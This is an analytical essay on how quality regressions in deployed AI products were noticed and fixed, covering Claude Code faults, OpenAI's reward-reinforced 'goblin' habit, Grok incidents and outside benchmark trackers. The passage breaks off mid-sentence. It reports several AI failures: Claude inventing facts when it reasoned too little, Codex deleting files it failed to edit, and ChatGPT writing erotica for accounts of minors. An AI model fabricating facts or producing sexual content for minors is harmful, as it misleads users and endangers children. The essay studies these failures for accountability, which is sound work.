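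By 30 August, Anthropic had admitted on its status page that Opus 4.1 had given some users worse answers from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on the 28th. Willison, who quotes the notice in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found it notable because complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic attributed the problem to a rollout of its inference stack (the software that runs the model), but the models and dates match those of the corrupted output. If it was the same fault, Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1 five days before removing it from Sonnet 4.

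The remaining fault involved two errors, one of which had been hiding the other. To choose each token, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate, discards the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. On TPUs, several chips share this work, and some steps kept the probabilities to more decimal places than others. Two steps could identify different candidates as the most likely, just as 0.5004 and 0.5001 become identical when rounded to three places. Sometimes the most likely candidate dropped out altogether. Anthropic had seen this in December 2024, on a setting that should always choose the most likely token, and had added a workaround.

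In late August 2025 the engineers rewrote this code to remove the cause and took out the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely candidates. Under some conditions the shortcut returned completely wrong candidates. Whether this happened depended on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

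Anthropic rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and listed the fault as resolved in a status notice on 8 September (San Francisco time). Engineers then noticed that user reports about Opus 3 fitted the same bug, and they rolled back the change for that model on 12 September. This is the clearest evidence in the 2025 series that users' reports led to a repair. The evidence is weaker for Sonnet 4. Anthropic had listed it as affected in the status notice, but engineers could never reproduce the bug on it and rolled back the change as a precaution.

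The acknowledgement delays differed greatly. Anthropic admitted the problem with Opus 4.1 within five days of its start. It didn't describe the routing fault until 8 September, about a month after the first reports and four days after deploying the fix, so the repair delay was negative. In that notice, Anthropic mentioned an incident it had opened the week before, which may have been an earlier, vaguer admission. It fully explained all three problems on 17 September.

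### Three Claude Code faults, March and April 2026

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026 with the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks about a task, set to high. Some users then waited so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its own tests was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. A message inside the program explained the change.

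Users soon began to report that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded by adding a start-up notice and an on-screen selector to make the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, perhaps because they were content with it or because they did not know about it. At least one user had missed the announcement. richardjennings, commenting below a post by Boris Cherny (bcherny), the head of Claude Code, wrote that they learned of the new default only when output quality "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day of work as a result.

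Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April, 34 days after the change. Noticing the problem can have taken only part of this time, since Anthropic dates the first complaints to soon after the rollout. For much of the delay, the company knew what it had changed and that some users disliked it, but had not decided to reverse it.

Anthropic introduced the second fault on 26 March while trying to save users time and money. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for its earlier edits remain available at each turn. Anthropic also stores recent conversations temporarily in a cache to make the next request faster and cheaper, but removes them after a period of inactivity. A user who came back after more than an hour would have to wait while the servers processed the whole conversation again. To reduce this processing, Claude Code was supposed to discard the older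 reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, it kept discarding reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session.

Claude still had a record of its actions but less and less of the reasoning behind them. It repeated itself and made odd tool choices. If a user sent a message mid-task, Claude could lose even the reasoning behind the current step. Requests also stopped matching the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their allowance faster than expected.

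Anthropic described sessions left idle for an hour as a "corner case". Willison (2026) had 11 such sessions open when he read the explanation and had recently closed dozens more. He estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new sessions. A situation that is rare for the average user may be routine for the heaviest users, who are also likely to know how to write a good bug report. The engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April.

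The last fault was an instruction in the system prompt. Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, so when Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it also told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Claude's code got worse. Engineers who were already investigating the complaints removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They took the instruction out on 20 April.

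Staff tests, rather than any particular bug report, seem to have exposed the word limit. Users may have noticed it too, but they were already complaining about so much that another decline would have been hard to pick out. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published the day the limit took effect, describes people on X, GitHub and Reddit who had spent weeks swapping anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed.

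Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April and reset every subscriber's usage limits. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that the explanation was constructive but came roughly seven weeks after the first change. According to Fortune (2026), some users said the company's earlier responses left them feeling "gaslit", and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

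### Why users contradicted one another

Each fault spared a large group of people, who could truthfully say that Claude was working well.

| Fault | Live | Fixed | Days | Some of those spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | Users of models other than Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Customers of Amazon's and Google's platforms |
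| Wrong candidates | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 | Customers of Amazon's and Google's platforms |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Users who chose high effort themselves |
| Discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Users who never left a session idle for an hour |
| Word limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Programmers using the API directly |

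On 27 August 2025, a user of Opus 4.1 on Anthropic's own service might have found Thai characters in an answer. A user of Sonnet 4 on Google's platform would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong, since misrouting there affected fewer than one request in 250,000. By 29 August the Opus problem was gone, but a traffic change was sending far more Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's service to the wrong servers. User posts would have suggested that Claude was getting better and worse at the same time. Anthropic saw complaints jump that day but did not immediately connect them with the traffic change, which looked like a standard adjustment.

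One person could also have run into several of the 2026 faults in a confusing sequence. A programmer who left sessions open overnight and never changed the effort setting might have found Claude shallow from 4 March and also forgetful from 26 March. On 7 April it would have become more thorough but stayed forgetful. It would have worked properly from 10 April, once the programmer had installed the update, and then got worse again on 16 April. If the programmer had asked for help on a forum, someone could have suggested a fix that had worked in their own case, such as raising the effort level, and it would have solved only one of the two faults.

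Some complaints were probably unrelated to these faults. Mint quotes one user who found Claude Code superficial, which fits the lower effort setting, and another who said it took minutes to read a simple document. None of the three changes explains the slowness, and the effort change should have made Claude Code faster.

### The Laurenzo audit

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed the most detailed user report of either series, issue 42796 in Claude Code's public GitHub list. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she filed it on 2 April 2026 under the title "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates", and within days it had 293 comments and more than 2,200 reactions. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as saying that her team had "data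 mined months of logs" to understand a decline that started in February. TechRadar reports that she said every senior engineer on the team had similar experiences.

The analysis seems to be based on one engineer's logs. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) presents the same totals and explains that Claude wrote the text from his data. The analysis covers 6,852 session files from four projects between 30 January and 1 April. The files contain 234,760 tool calls (such as reading or editing a file) and 17,871 thinking blocks, which are the passages of reasoning that Claude writes before it acts.

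#### Method and findings

Claude Code began hiding the thinking blocks in early March, and from 12 March all of them were empty in the logs. The audit estimated the length of the hidden blocks from their "signatures", strings of characters that accompany each block. In 7,146 blocks with visible text, signature length closely tracked reasoning length, with a correlation of 0.971. The estimated median length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March.

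Claude's behaviour also changed. Up to 12 February, it read 6.6 files for each edit, but between 8 and 23 March it read 2.0. The share of edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Between the same two periods, user interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls, and they reached 11.4 in the last days of the data.

Another measure came from a "stop hook", a script that checks Claude's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "should I continue" and "good stopping point", and makes Claude keep working if it finds one. According to the audit, the script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before that date.

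These numbers are less reliable than they look. The user added each phrase to the script after a specific incident, so he may not have had the script until about 8 March, in which case the earlier zero shows only that the phrases weren't being counted. The 173 is also uncertain, because the audit's breakdown by type adds up to 149 and its daily counts to 176. The early period offers little data for comparison, with only about 1,200 edits against nearly 15,000 in the 8–23 March period. He had also changed how he used Claude, going from one to three sessions at a time in February to between five and ten or more, across ten projects, in early March.

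The scaling-up cannot explain everything, because Claude was already reading only 2.8 files per edit in the week of 16 February, before the extra sessions began. Something about the work or the model had changed by then, and the estimated length of Claude's reasoning had also fallen.

#### What Anthropic confirmed

The audit attributed the decline in March to the hiding of the thinking blocks, since more than half were hidden by 8 March, the day someone else had reported worse quality. On Monday 6 April, about four hours after someone posted the GitHub issue to Hacker News (*Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*), Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw, not how much Claude thought. He also confirmed that Anthropic had lowered the default effort, which he dated to 3 March. The two changes came within days of each other, so a user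 looking at logs could easily have blamed the hidden reasoning for the effects of the lower effort setting.

Anthropic's later explanation at least partly supports the audit's complaint about March. The lower effort setting was in effect for most of that month, and the bug that discarded reasoning was present during the last week of the data, when interruptions were most frequent. The audit ended two weeks before Anthropic introduced the word limits, so it provides no evidence about their effect.

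But none of the three faults can explain a decline in February, because the earliest began on 4 March. Cherny attributed the shorter reasoning to Claude Code's switch to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to think. The switch came on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 arrived. He said adaptive thinking tends to work better than a fixed allowance. The audit doesn't give separate figures for each model, so it may partly be comparing Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, as well as adaptive thinking with the older method.

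Some evidence against adaptive thinking came from sessions that users in the Hacker News discussion had submitted with the feedback command. They posted the session identifiers, and bcherny read five of the transcripts. Anthropic's records showed that all the requests had used high effort, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number for a payment service, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. bcherny wrote that the data pointed to adaptive thinking giving some turns too little reasoning, that his team was investigating, and that users could switch adaptive thinking off in the meantime. One user replied that switching it off made a huge difference, and another that the results were still poor.

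People submitted the five transcripts because they were bad, so they cannot show how common the fault was. But they let an engineer rule out one cause and propose another within hours, which months of complaints that Claude felt stupid could not have done. Anthropic's 23 April explanation does not mention adaptive thinking, so the February part of Laurenzo's complaint remains unexplained.

The public GitHub issue did not reflect this progress. Anthropic had closed it, and one commenter asked Cherny why he was describing a possible bug on Hacker News, where few Claude Code users would see it, instead of on the issue. On 7 April, the day after Cherny's first reply, Anthropic restored high effort as the default. The timing suggests the attention helped, although the company credited feedback from customers in general.

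### Codex in autumn 2025

OpenAI's Codex team responded to similar complaints by asking for more reports. Reports that Codex had got worse had been increasing since around the launch of its GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025, but the team saw no immediate problem in its own usage or main product statistics. In late October it announced an investigation, though it had not yet found anything wrong. The next day it released a new version of the `/feedback` command, which let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it. Soon the team was sorting through more than 100 reports a day, according to Tibo.

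Some of the faults they found were small and would have been hard to see in an average. Users had reported answers that switched language mid-sentence, in one example from English to Korean. The engineers traced this to a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose, and estimated that it had affected less than 0.25% of sessions. They also looked for faulty machines without relying on reports, by modelling which users came back from one hour to the next and comparing the hardware that had served them. Some older machines did slightly worse in this analysis and in direct tests, so the team removed them. Other reports led the engineers to cases in which Codex failed to edit a file, then deleted it and tried to write it again, which meant the file was lost if Codex was interrupted between the two steps.

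In January 2026, johnzfitch reported the regression that the investigation missed, which left almost no trace in conversations. Before the main program started, a security routine in Codex removed certain settings, including some that other programs use to find fast mathematical libraries. Calculations that Codex launched could still run correctly, but johnzfitch measured one that took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. No error message appeared, and the settings were still intact in the user's own terminal.

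He connected the change with a cluster of earlier reports about missing settings, then wrote a short test that anyone at OpenAI could run. Those reports had contained a useful clue, but none had led to a repair until he did this.

### The promises of September 2025

After the server faults of 2025, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, continuous evaluations on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating reports without sacrificing privacy. Seven months later it was explaining another slow diagnosis, and in both accounts it described early complaints as hard to distinguish from "normal variation in user feedback". Anthropic published its full explanation 43 days after the first fault began in 2025 and 50 days after the first one began in 2026.

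That comparison is a little harsh, because the 2025 promises were mostly about the servers, and the 2026 faults were in the harness. A test that sends questions directly to the model would not load a session that a user had left idle. Anthropic says that in 2026 it could immediately confirm that the API and the systems running the models were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it took weeks to find the server faults. The new evaluations may have made the faster check possible, though Anthropic does not say so. Cherny's quick reading of the five transcripts also suggests that engineers could follow up a report with the tools they had, at least when users submitted the session.

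In April 2026 Anthropic made new promises that were better suited to the harness. More employees would use the public version of Claude Code, and every change to its system prompt would go through a broad set of tests for each model. Changes that might make Claude less capable would get longer trial periods and reach users gradually. The company also promised to explain product decisions through a new X account and central GitHub threads, which might prevent another case where the best information was in a Hacker News comment.

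Anthropic also promised to improve the tool that reviews code before release. In October 2026, InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* reported that Claude was writing roughly 90% of Claude Code and that, according to the team, nobody had a complete mental picture of the program. The team described one change that had gone through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and acknowledged that it still lacked one control.

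## A habit that grew over several releases: goblins in OpenAI's models

Over several releases, OpenAI's models developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI could not date this habit as precisely as Anthropic eventually dated each of the Claude faults, which was to within a day or so. ChatGPT told Barron Roth, a product manager, that a flaw in his code was a "classic little goblin", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene*. He counted more than 20 unprompted goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) contrasts the habit with bugs that cause a sudden drop in a test score and can be traced to a specific change.

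### November 2025: counting odd words

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company began to investigate words and phrases the model overused. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

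A rise of 175% makes a word 2.75 times as common, but a rare word can still be rare after such a rise. OpenAI gives no absolute rates. If, for example, the word "goblin" had gone from appearing in 4 of every 10,000 answers to 11, someone who read 50 answers a day would have gone from seeing it about every 50 days to about every 18. Hardly anyone would notice, and each use would look harmless on its own. By contrast, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* (August 2026) describes how a single swearword startled its writer, who soon found colleagues and Reddit users who had noticed the same change. The cause of that change is unconfirmed.

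A small change in how often a model uses a rare word shows up only in a count over a great many conversations, and someone has to choose the word first. The users had complained about tone in general, so without the researcher's request, the check might have covered other tics and missed this one.

The habit probably began before GPT-5.1, and OpenAI concedes that it may have. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that "gremlin" first appeared in the blogger's own chats on 23 November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o. "Gremlin" became frequent in March and April 2025, and "goblin" first appeared on 27 March, more than seven months before GPT-5.1 was released in November. One person's chats cannot show how common the words were, but they cast doubt on that release as the starting date.

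The blog Ace Linguist had assumed the creatures were a deliberate attempt to sound like Tumblr, a social network whose users often call themselves goblins. A user who believes that has no reason to report a fault. The blog also speculates that OpenAI had trained its models on posts from Tumblr and Reddit. This is unproven, but it would fit OpenAI's later explanation, because rewards can only reinforce words that a model already uses at least occasionally.

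OpenAI did not find the November figures especially alarming, and its account mentions no further investigation until the following March.

### March 2026: users and staff notice

The rise after GPT-5.4 was much easier to see. Around 10 March 2026, within days of the release, pants2 posted *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* on Hacker News, reporting that ChatGPT now used the word "goblin" in almost every conversation. In one chat it appeared three times in four messages, including in the phrase "hiding exclusions like little goblins". The post linked to two Reddit threads with the same complaint, and another user reported getting goblins and gremlins once an hour. OpenAI's staff had also noticed the increase.

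The people in pants2's thread could only guess at the cause. One suggested that such metaphors pack a lot of meaning into a single word, and another that OpenAI had added a watermark, a hidden pattern for identifying AI-written text, and overdone it. A third thought the model had picked up engineers' slang, perhaps with some reinforcement from training. Someone with 20 years in engineering replied that they couldn't remember hearing the phrase at work. Nobody in the thread mentioned ChatGPT's personality settings, which turned out to account for most of the mentions of goblins.

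### Locating the source

ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt. The Nerdy prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to use playful language against pretension. When OpenAI broke down its traffic by personality, it found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

These two percentages are enough to compare how often goblins appeared with and without Nerdy:

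- Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 26.7 times the average rate.
- All other responses: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 ≈ 0.34 times the average rate.
- Nerdy compared with the rest: 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78.

Nerdy responses therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. For example, if 100,000 responses contained 300 goblin mentions, the 2,500 Nerdy responses would have about 200, or one per 12.5 responses, and the other 97,500 would have about 100, or one per 975.

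OpenAI argued that the word would have been spread more evenly if the model had merely picked up an internet fashion. The ratio alone could have another explanation, since people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games, which often feature goblins. But their interests can hardly have changed enough between two releases to explain the increases that PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports from OpenAI's chart.

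| Personality | Change in goblin mentions, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Multiple of the GPT-5.2 level |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | fell | below 1 |

Someone with the Professional setting would have seen fewer goblins than before, while a colleague with Nerdy was seeing 40 times as many.

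### From one personality to the others

The Nerdy prompt explained why that personality was playful, but not why mentions of goblins kept increasing from release to release. OpenAI suspected that the cause was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which reward signals score the model's answers. Training on user ratings had similarly contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

OpenAI's researchers used Codex to compare answers from this stage that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not, so a difference in subject could not explain a difference in score. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This figure does not measure how large the advantage was, but even a small advantage can build up because training applies the reward repeatedly.

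OpenAI had used this reward only with the Nerdy prompt. But all the personalities share one set of weights, so training one of them can change the others. To check, the researchers tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, both with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. In an invented example, the rate might quadruple in each, from 2% to 8% of answers with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.08% without it.

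OpenAI describes how reusing the model's answers could then make the habit permanent. The Nerdy reward favours some answers that mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often during training. Engineers then use some of the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning. A model trained on these examples learns to mention goblins even if no reward for them remains. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also came up too often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

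In training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, but in actual use they increased 40-fold with Nerdy and only 1.6-fold with the default personality. The evidence doesn't explain this difference. Later training may have suppressed the habit outside Nerdy, or the training samples may have been unlike ordinary conversations. OpenAI therefore has better evidence that the habit spread than it has of how much of the spread reached the average user.

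An academic experiment prompted by the case suggests why some habits spread and others do not. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. They then tested each of the 120 resulting models under other prompts. When a model learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely, but when it learned to do so under some other prompts, the habit mostly stayed confined to them. The more the model's internal state under the training prompt differed from its state with no system prompt, the more the behaviour tended to stay confined to that prompt (average correlation 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other).

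Earlier training also affected how closely the habit was tied to one prompt. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then repeated the training under another prompt, the gap in goblin mentions between that prompt and the rest shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Part of this is unsurprising, since the first round had already trained the model to mention goblins by default. But OpenAI's fine-tuning data could have had a similar effect, turning a habit of one personality into a habit of the whole model. The experiment used examples rather than rewards, and models with only 4 and 8 billion parameters, so it supports OpenAI's explanation only indirectly.

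### GPT-5.5 and the instruction in Codex

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded the Nerdy personality from the comparison.

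Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. Retraining the model would have been slow, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's system prompt never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, the instruction appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words. PC Gamer called it a "band aid solution", which is fair for GPT-5.5 because the habit remained in the weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the model to mention goblins again.

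Many people learned of the habit from the instruction meant to suppress it, which went online in April with Codex's public code. By 28 April, when Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on his blog, it was spreading on social media. Ethan Mollick, who had been among the first to complain about GPT-4 in 2023, reasoned in a post that companies keep such prompts short, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the line (Engadget, *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*). Nik Pash, an employee on the Codex team, seemed to confirm the problem on X before the company had issued a statement, according to Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’*. OpenAI published its full explanation on 29 April, 50 days after pants2's post and about six weeks after retiring Nerdy.

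### Seeing it, taking it seriously, removing it

If the case began with GPT-5.1, OpenAI saw the pattern within weeks, since both the launch and the first count were in November. It then took about four months to treat the habit as a problem worth tracing. Removing the habit took longer still because GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the first model that could be free of it was the one after. OpenAI therefore could not yet show in its April account whether the new training had worked.

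The four-month delay is the hardest to judge. A large model must have many small quirks, and few of them deserve an investigation. In November, OpenAI knew only that two uncommon, inoffensive words had become more common. But it could have repeated the count with little effort at each release, and an earlier warning might have helped it find the reward before it began to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't say when that training began, so it is unclear how much earlier the warning needed to come.

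The goblins did little damage, but a reward could spread a worse behaviour in the same way. A researcher named Riedl told Northeastern University (2026) that "we're lucky if it's goblins", and he expects more such behaviours to slip through as companies release models faster.

### What staff can see

Employees reported the goblins at each stage: the safety researcher in November, colleagues after GPT-5.4, and the people who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. The testers caught the habit before the model's release, when no user could have. Staff can also check an impression against data that outsiders lack. They can count how often a word appears across all of ChatGPT's traffic, sort the results by personality, and look at the answers that a reward scored highly in training.

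*goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an outsider's attempt to investigate with about an hour of single-question tests. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The post concluded that these results were evidence against training rewards as the cause, whereas OpenAI found that training rewards were the cause.

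The tests were too small and too unlike ordinary use to settle the question. If goblins appear in one answer in a thousand, ten attempts have only a 1% chance of producing one. A one-word answer is also too short for a metaphor. One commenter, who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour, reported that goblins and tiny hats turned up every other turn after he said he liked them.

Outsiders can rarely look up a developer's own counts of verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of current models, found no general measure of them in xAI's documentation for Grok 4.7 and relied on three users' comments from one thread.

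Staff reports also have weaknesses. Employees may use a product differently from most customers, as the Codex team found in autumn 2025, when its own use showed no immediate problem. An employee who reports a problem also has to persuade colleagues, some of whom may find a "little goblin" charming. And staff reports stay inside the company, so they don't help users who wonder whether they have imagined a change. The people comparing goblin mentions on Hacker News in March did not know that OpenAI had counted such mentions four months earlier.

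## Journalists and outside monitoring

OpenAI's staff could count mentions of goblins across all of ChatGPT's traffic. Outsiders don't have that access, but journalists can test a system, publish the result and ask the developer to explain it. Programmers and academics can send a model the same prompts every hour or every day, so that they have earlier answers to compare when something changes.

### Checking what users had posted

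In the Grok cases of 2025, users mostly noticed the faults first and reporters then checked them. When Grok began bringing up South Africa in unrelated threads, Wired collected examples and reported that the bot often started on topic and then veered away. 404 Media asked two computer scientists about the cause. They pointed to the system prompt, because someone who wanted to change a bot's output quickly, without caring what else changed, would edit that. Platformer, which cites both reports, adds that xAI's explanation essentially confirmed this theory.

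This didn't get the regression noticed any sooner, because users were already posting the replies. But it gave people who distrust screenshots a second source and a plausible cause.

A reporter's own test is better evidence of a fault than a collection of posts, but only if the fault is still present during the test. In February 2025, Nolan asked Grok the disputed questions about misinformation for an article that Fortune published on a Monday morning. Grok answered that "Elon Musk amplifies disinformation". xAI said it had removed the offending line on Sunday, so the test could support the claim of a repair but could no longer confirm the fault. Failed attempts to reproduce a fault are likewise weak evidence that it never existed, because it may already have been fixed.

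Press tests were most useful in January 2026, after X announced that Grok would no longer undress real people in pictures. Reporters tested Grok and still got such images. Without those tests, people would probably have assumed that the exposure window ended with the announcement.

### Asking for an explanation

Reporters can also ask the developer what happened, though the developer can ignore them. xAI left their questions about the South African replies unanswered for more than a day, then posted its explanation on X.

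It is impossible to tell whether the questions hurried xAI, because thousands of X users were asking the same thing. The other Grok cases suggest that the company gave more attention to its own platform than to the press. In February its co-founder answered X users within the day, while Fortune, which had written outside working hours, got no immediate reply. In November xAI replied to Engadget only with an insult.

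OpenAI has been more willing to answer, and its employees have talked to reporters. The public knows about the strange emails that reached Sam Altman in March 2025 because the New York Times interviewed dozens of current and former employees. This is the best example here of journalists getting an explanation the company had not volunteered, but the explanation came months after the emails.

### Faults that users have no reason to report

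On Monday 28 April 2025, the day OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, TechCrunch reported an unrelated fault in which ChatGPT would write erotica for users whose accounts gave their age as under 18.

According to Preston (2025) in The Verge, TechCrunch used a string of accounts with ages from 13 to 17 and asked ChatGPT to "talk dirty to me". ChatGPT refused only once. According to Mashable's *OpenAI is fixing a bug that may have let kids talk dirty* (2025), it reportedly encouraged minors in some cases. OpenAI blamed a bug, said its policies did not allow such responses to users under 18, and told TechCrunch it was "actively deploying a fix".

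The acknowledgement delay was zero because the admission appeared in the first known report. The noticing delay is unknown because OpenAI is not known to have said when the bug began. Without a start date, it is also unclear whether an update introduced the bug, and therefore whether it was a regression. The reporters could not settle this with their tests because they had no answers from an earlier version to compare.

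Such a fault could last because a 15-year-old who asks for erotica and gets it has no complaint, and reporting it would probably mean telling an adult. Adults cannot come across the fault by accident, because a safeguard for minors does not apply to their accounts. User ratings could also mislead, since a satisfied teenager might press thumbs-up. The people who wrote to Altman about their wonderful conversations were similarly happy with what they were getting.

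Somebody therefore has to think of the test, and reporters seem to get the idea from one another. A few days before TechCrunch's report, the Wall Street Journal had reported sexually explicit conversations between Meta's chatbot and underage users. In The Atlantic's *Sexting with Gemini* (2025), the writer describes setting up a Google account that spring for an invented 13-year-old and opening Google's chatbot. One newsroom's finding can lead others to check rival products for the same weakness, but reporters have no such prompt to look for a kind of fault that no journalist has written about.

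These tests show that a safeguard can fail, but they use only a few accounts and one type of request, so they cannot measure how often it fails in ordinary use.

Journalists tend to get an answer from OpenAI, but people who use its reporting form may not. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used the account of a supposed 13-year-old in Ireland to report 20 harmful ChatGPT answers on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. According to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the account received one reply during two weeks of monitoring in September 2025, seven days after reporting. OpenAI may have acted on some of the other reports without replying, but a teenager who made them would have had little sign that anyone had noticed.

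### A daily exam for Claude Code

Unlike journalists, who test a product when they have a reason to, a public tracker tests it every day, whether or not anyone has complained. MarginLab, which describes itself as independent of the leading model developers, runs one for Claude Code. Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem prompted the project, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*.

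Each day the tracker runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark that can be scored automatically, and records how many it solves. MarginLab chose tasks that were unlikely to be in the model's training data. The tracker uses the latest public release of Claude Code directly, so its results reflect the harness as well as the model and can reveal harness faults like those of spring 2026.

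In January 2026, qwesr123 posted *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* on Hacker News, reporting that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. The post got 760 points, so many programmers heard about the decline from a measurement rather than an anecdote.

The weight the drop deserves depends on the sample, because even an unchanged model will solve more tasks on some days than on others. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the tracker's later thresholds for a significant change at the 5% level. The last column shows them as numbers of tasks.

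| Period | Tasks | Change needed | Equivalent in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.8 points | 7 |
| One week | 350 | 4.8 points | 17 |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points | 32 |

If Claude Code normally solved 27 of the 50 tasks, it could solve only 21 on a given day by chance. A drop of 4 points would be far too small to detect in one day's results and slightly too small in one week's, but it is well above the four-week threshold. The tracker would therefore need at least about ten days to detect it.

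Some real faults did not last that long. Anthropic's word limits of April 2026 lowered scores on one of the company's own tests by 3% and were live for four days. The tracker would have run 200 tasks in that time, which still leaves a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points.

A 5% level also means about one comparison in 20 will look significant when nothing has changed, so someone who checks the daily figure all year can expect about 18 false alarms. The monthly figure is more reliable, but people are more likely to post about it when it happens to be low.

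The January drop probably wasn't due to chance alone, if similar thresholds applied at the time. Its cause is harder to identify, because the score reflects the model, the harness and the servers together. The faults that Anthropic described in April began too late to explain the drop. The tracker also records running time and the number of tool calls, which can help narrow down the cause. For example, if Claude Code solves fewer tasks while making many more tool calls, it may be repeating steps without making progress.

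### Comparing answers without grading them

The tracker needs so many tasks because each pass or fail contains very little information. Statisticians can get more out of each answer by testing only whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model, without checking whether the answers are right.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed such a test for companies that sell access to openly available models. A company might quietly serve a compressed copy to save money, for instance. The researchers took 25 snippets of Wikipedia and collected an average of ten continuations of each, both from the original model and from the service. They compared the continuations in pairs, counting the positions at which both had the same token. Their statistic is

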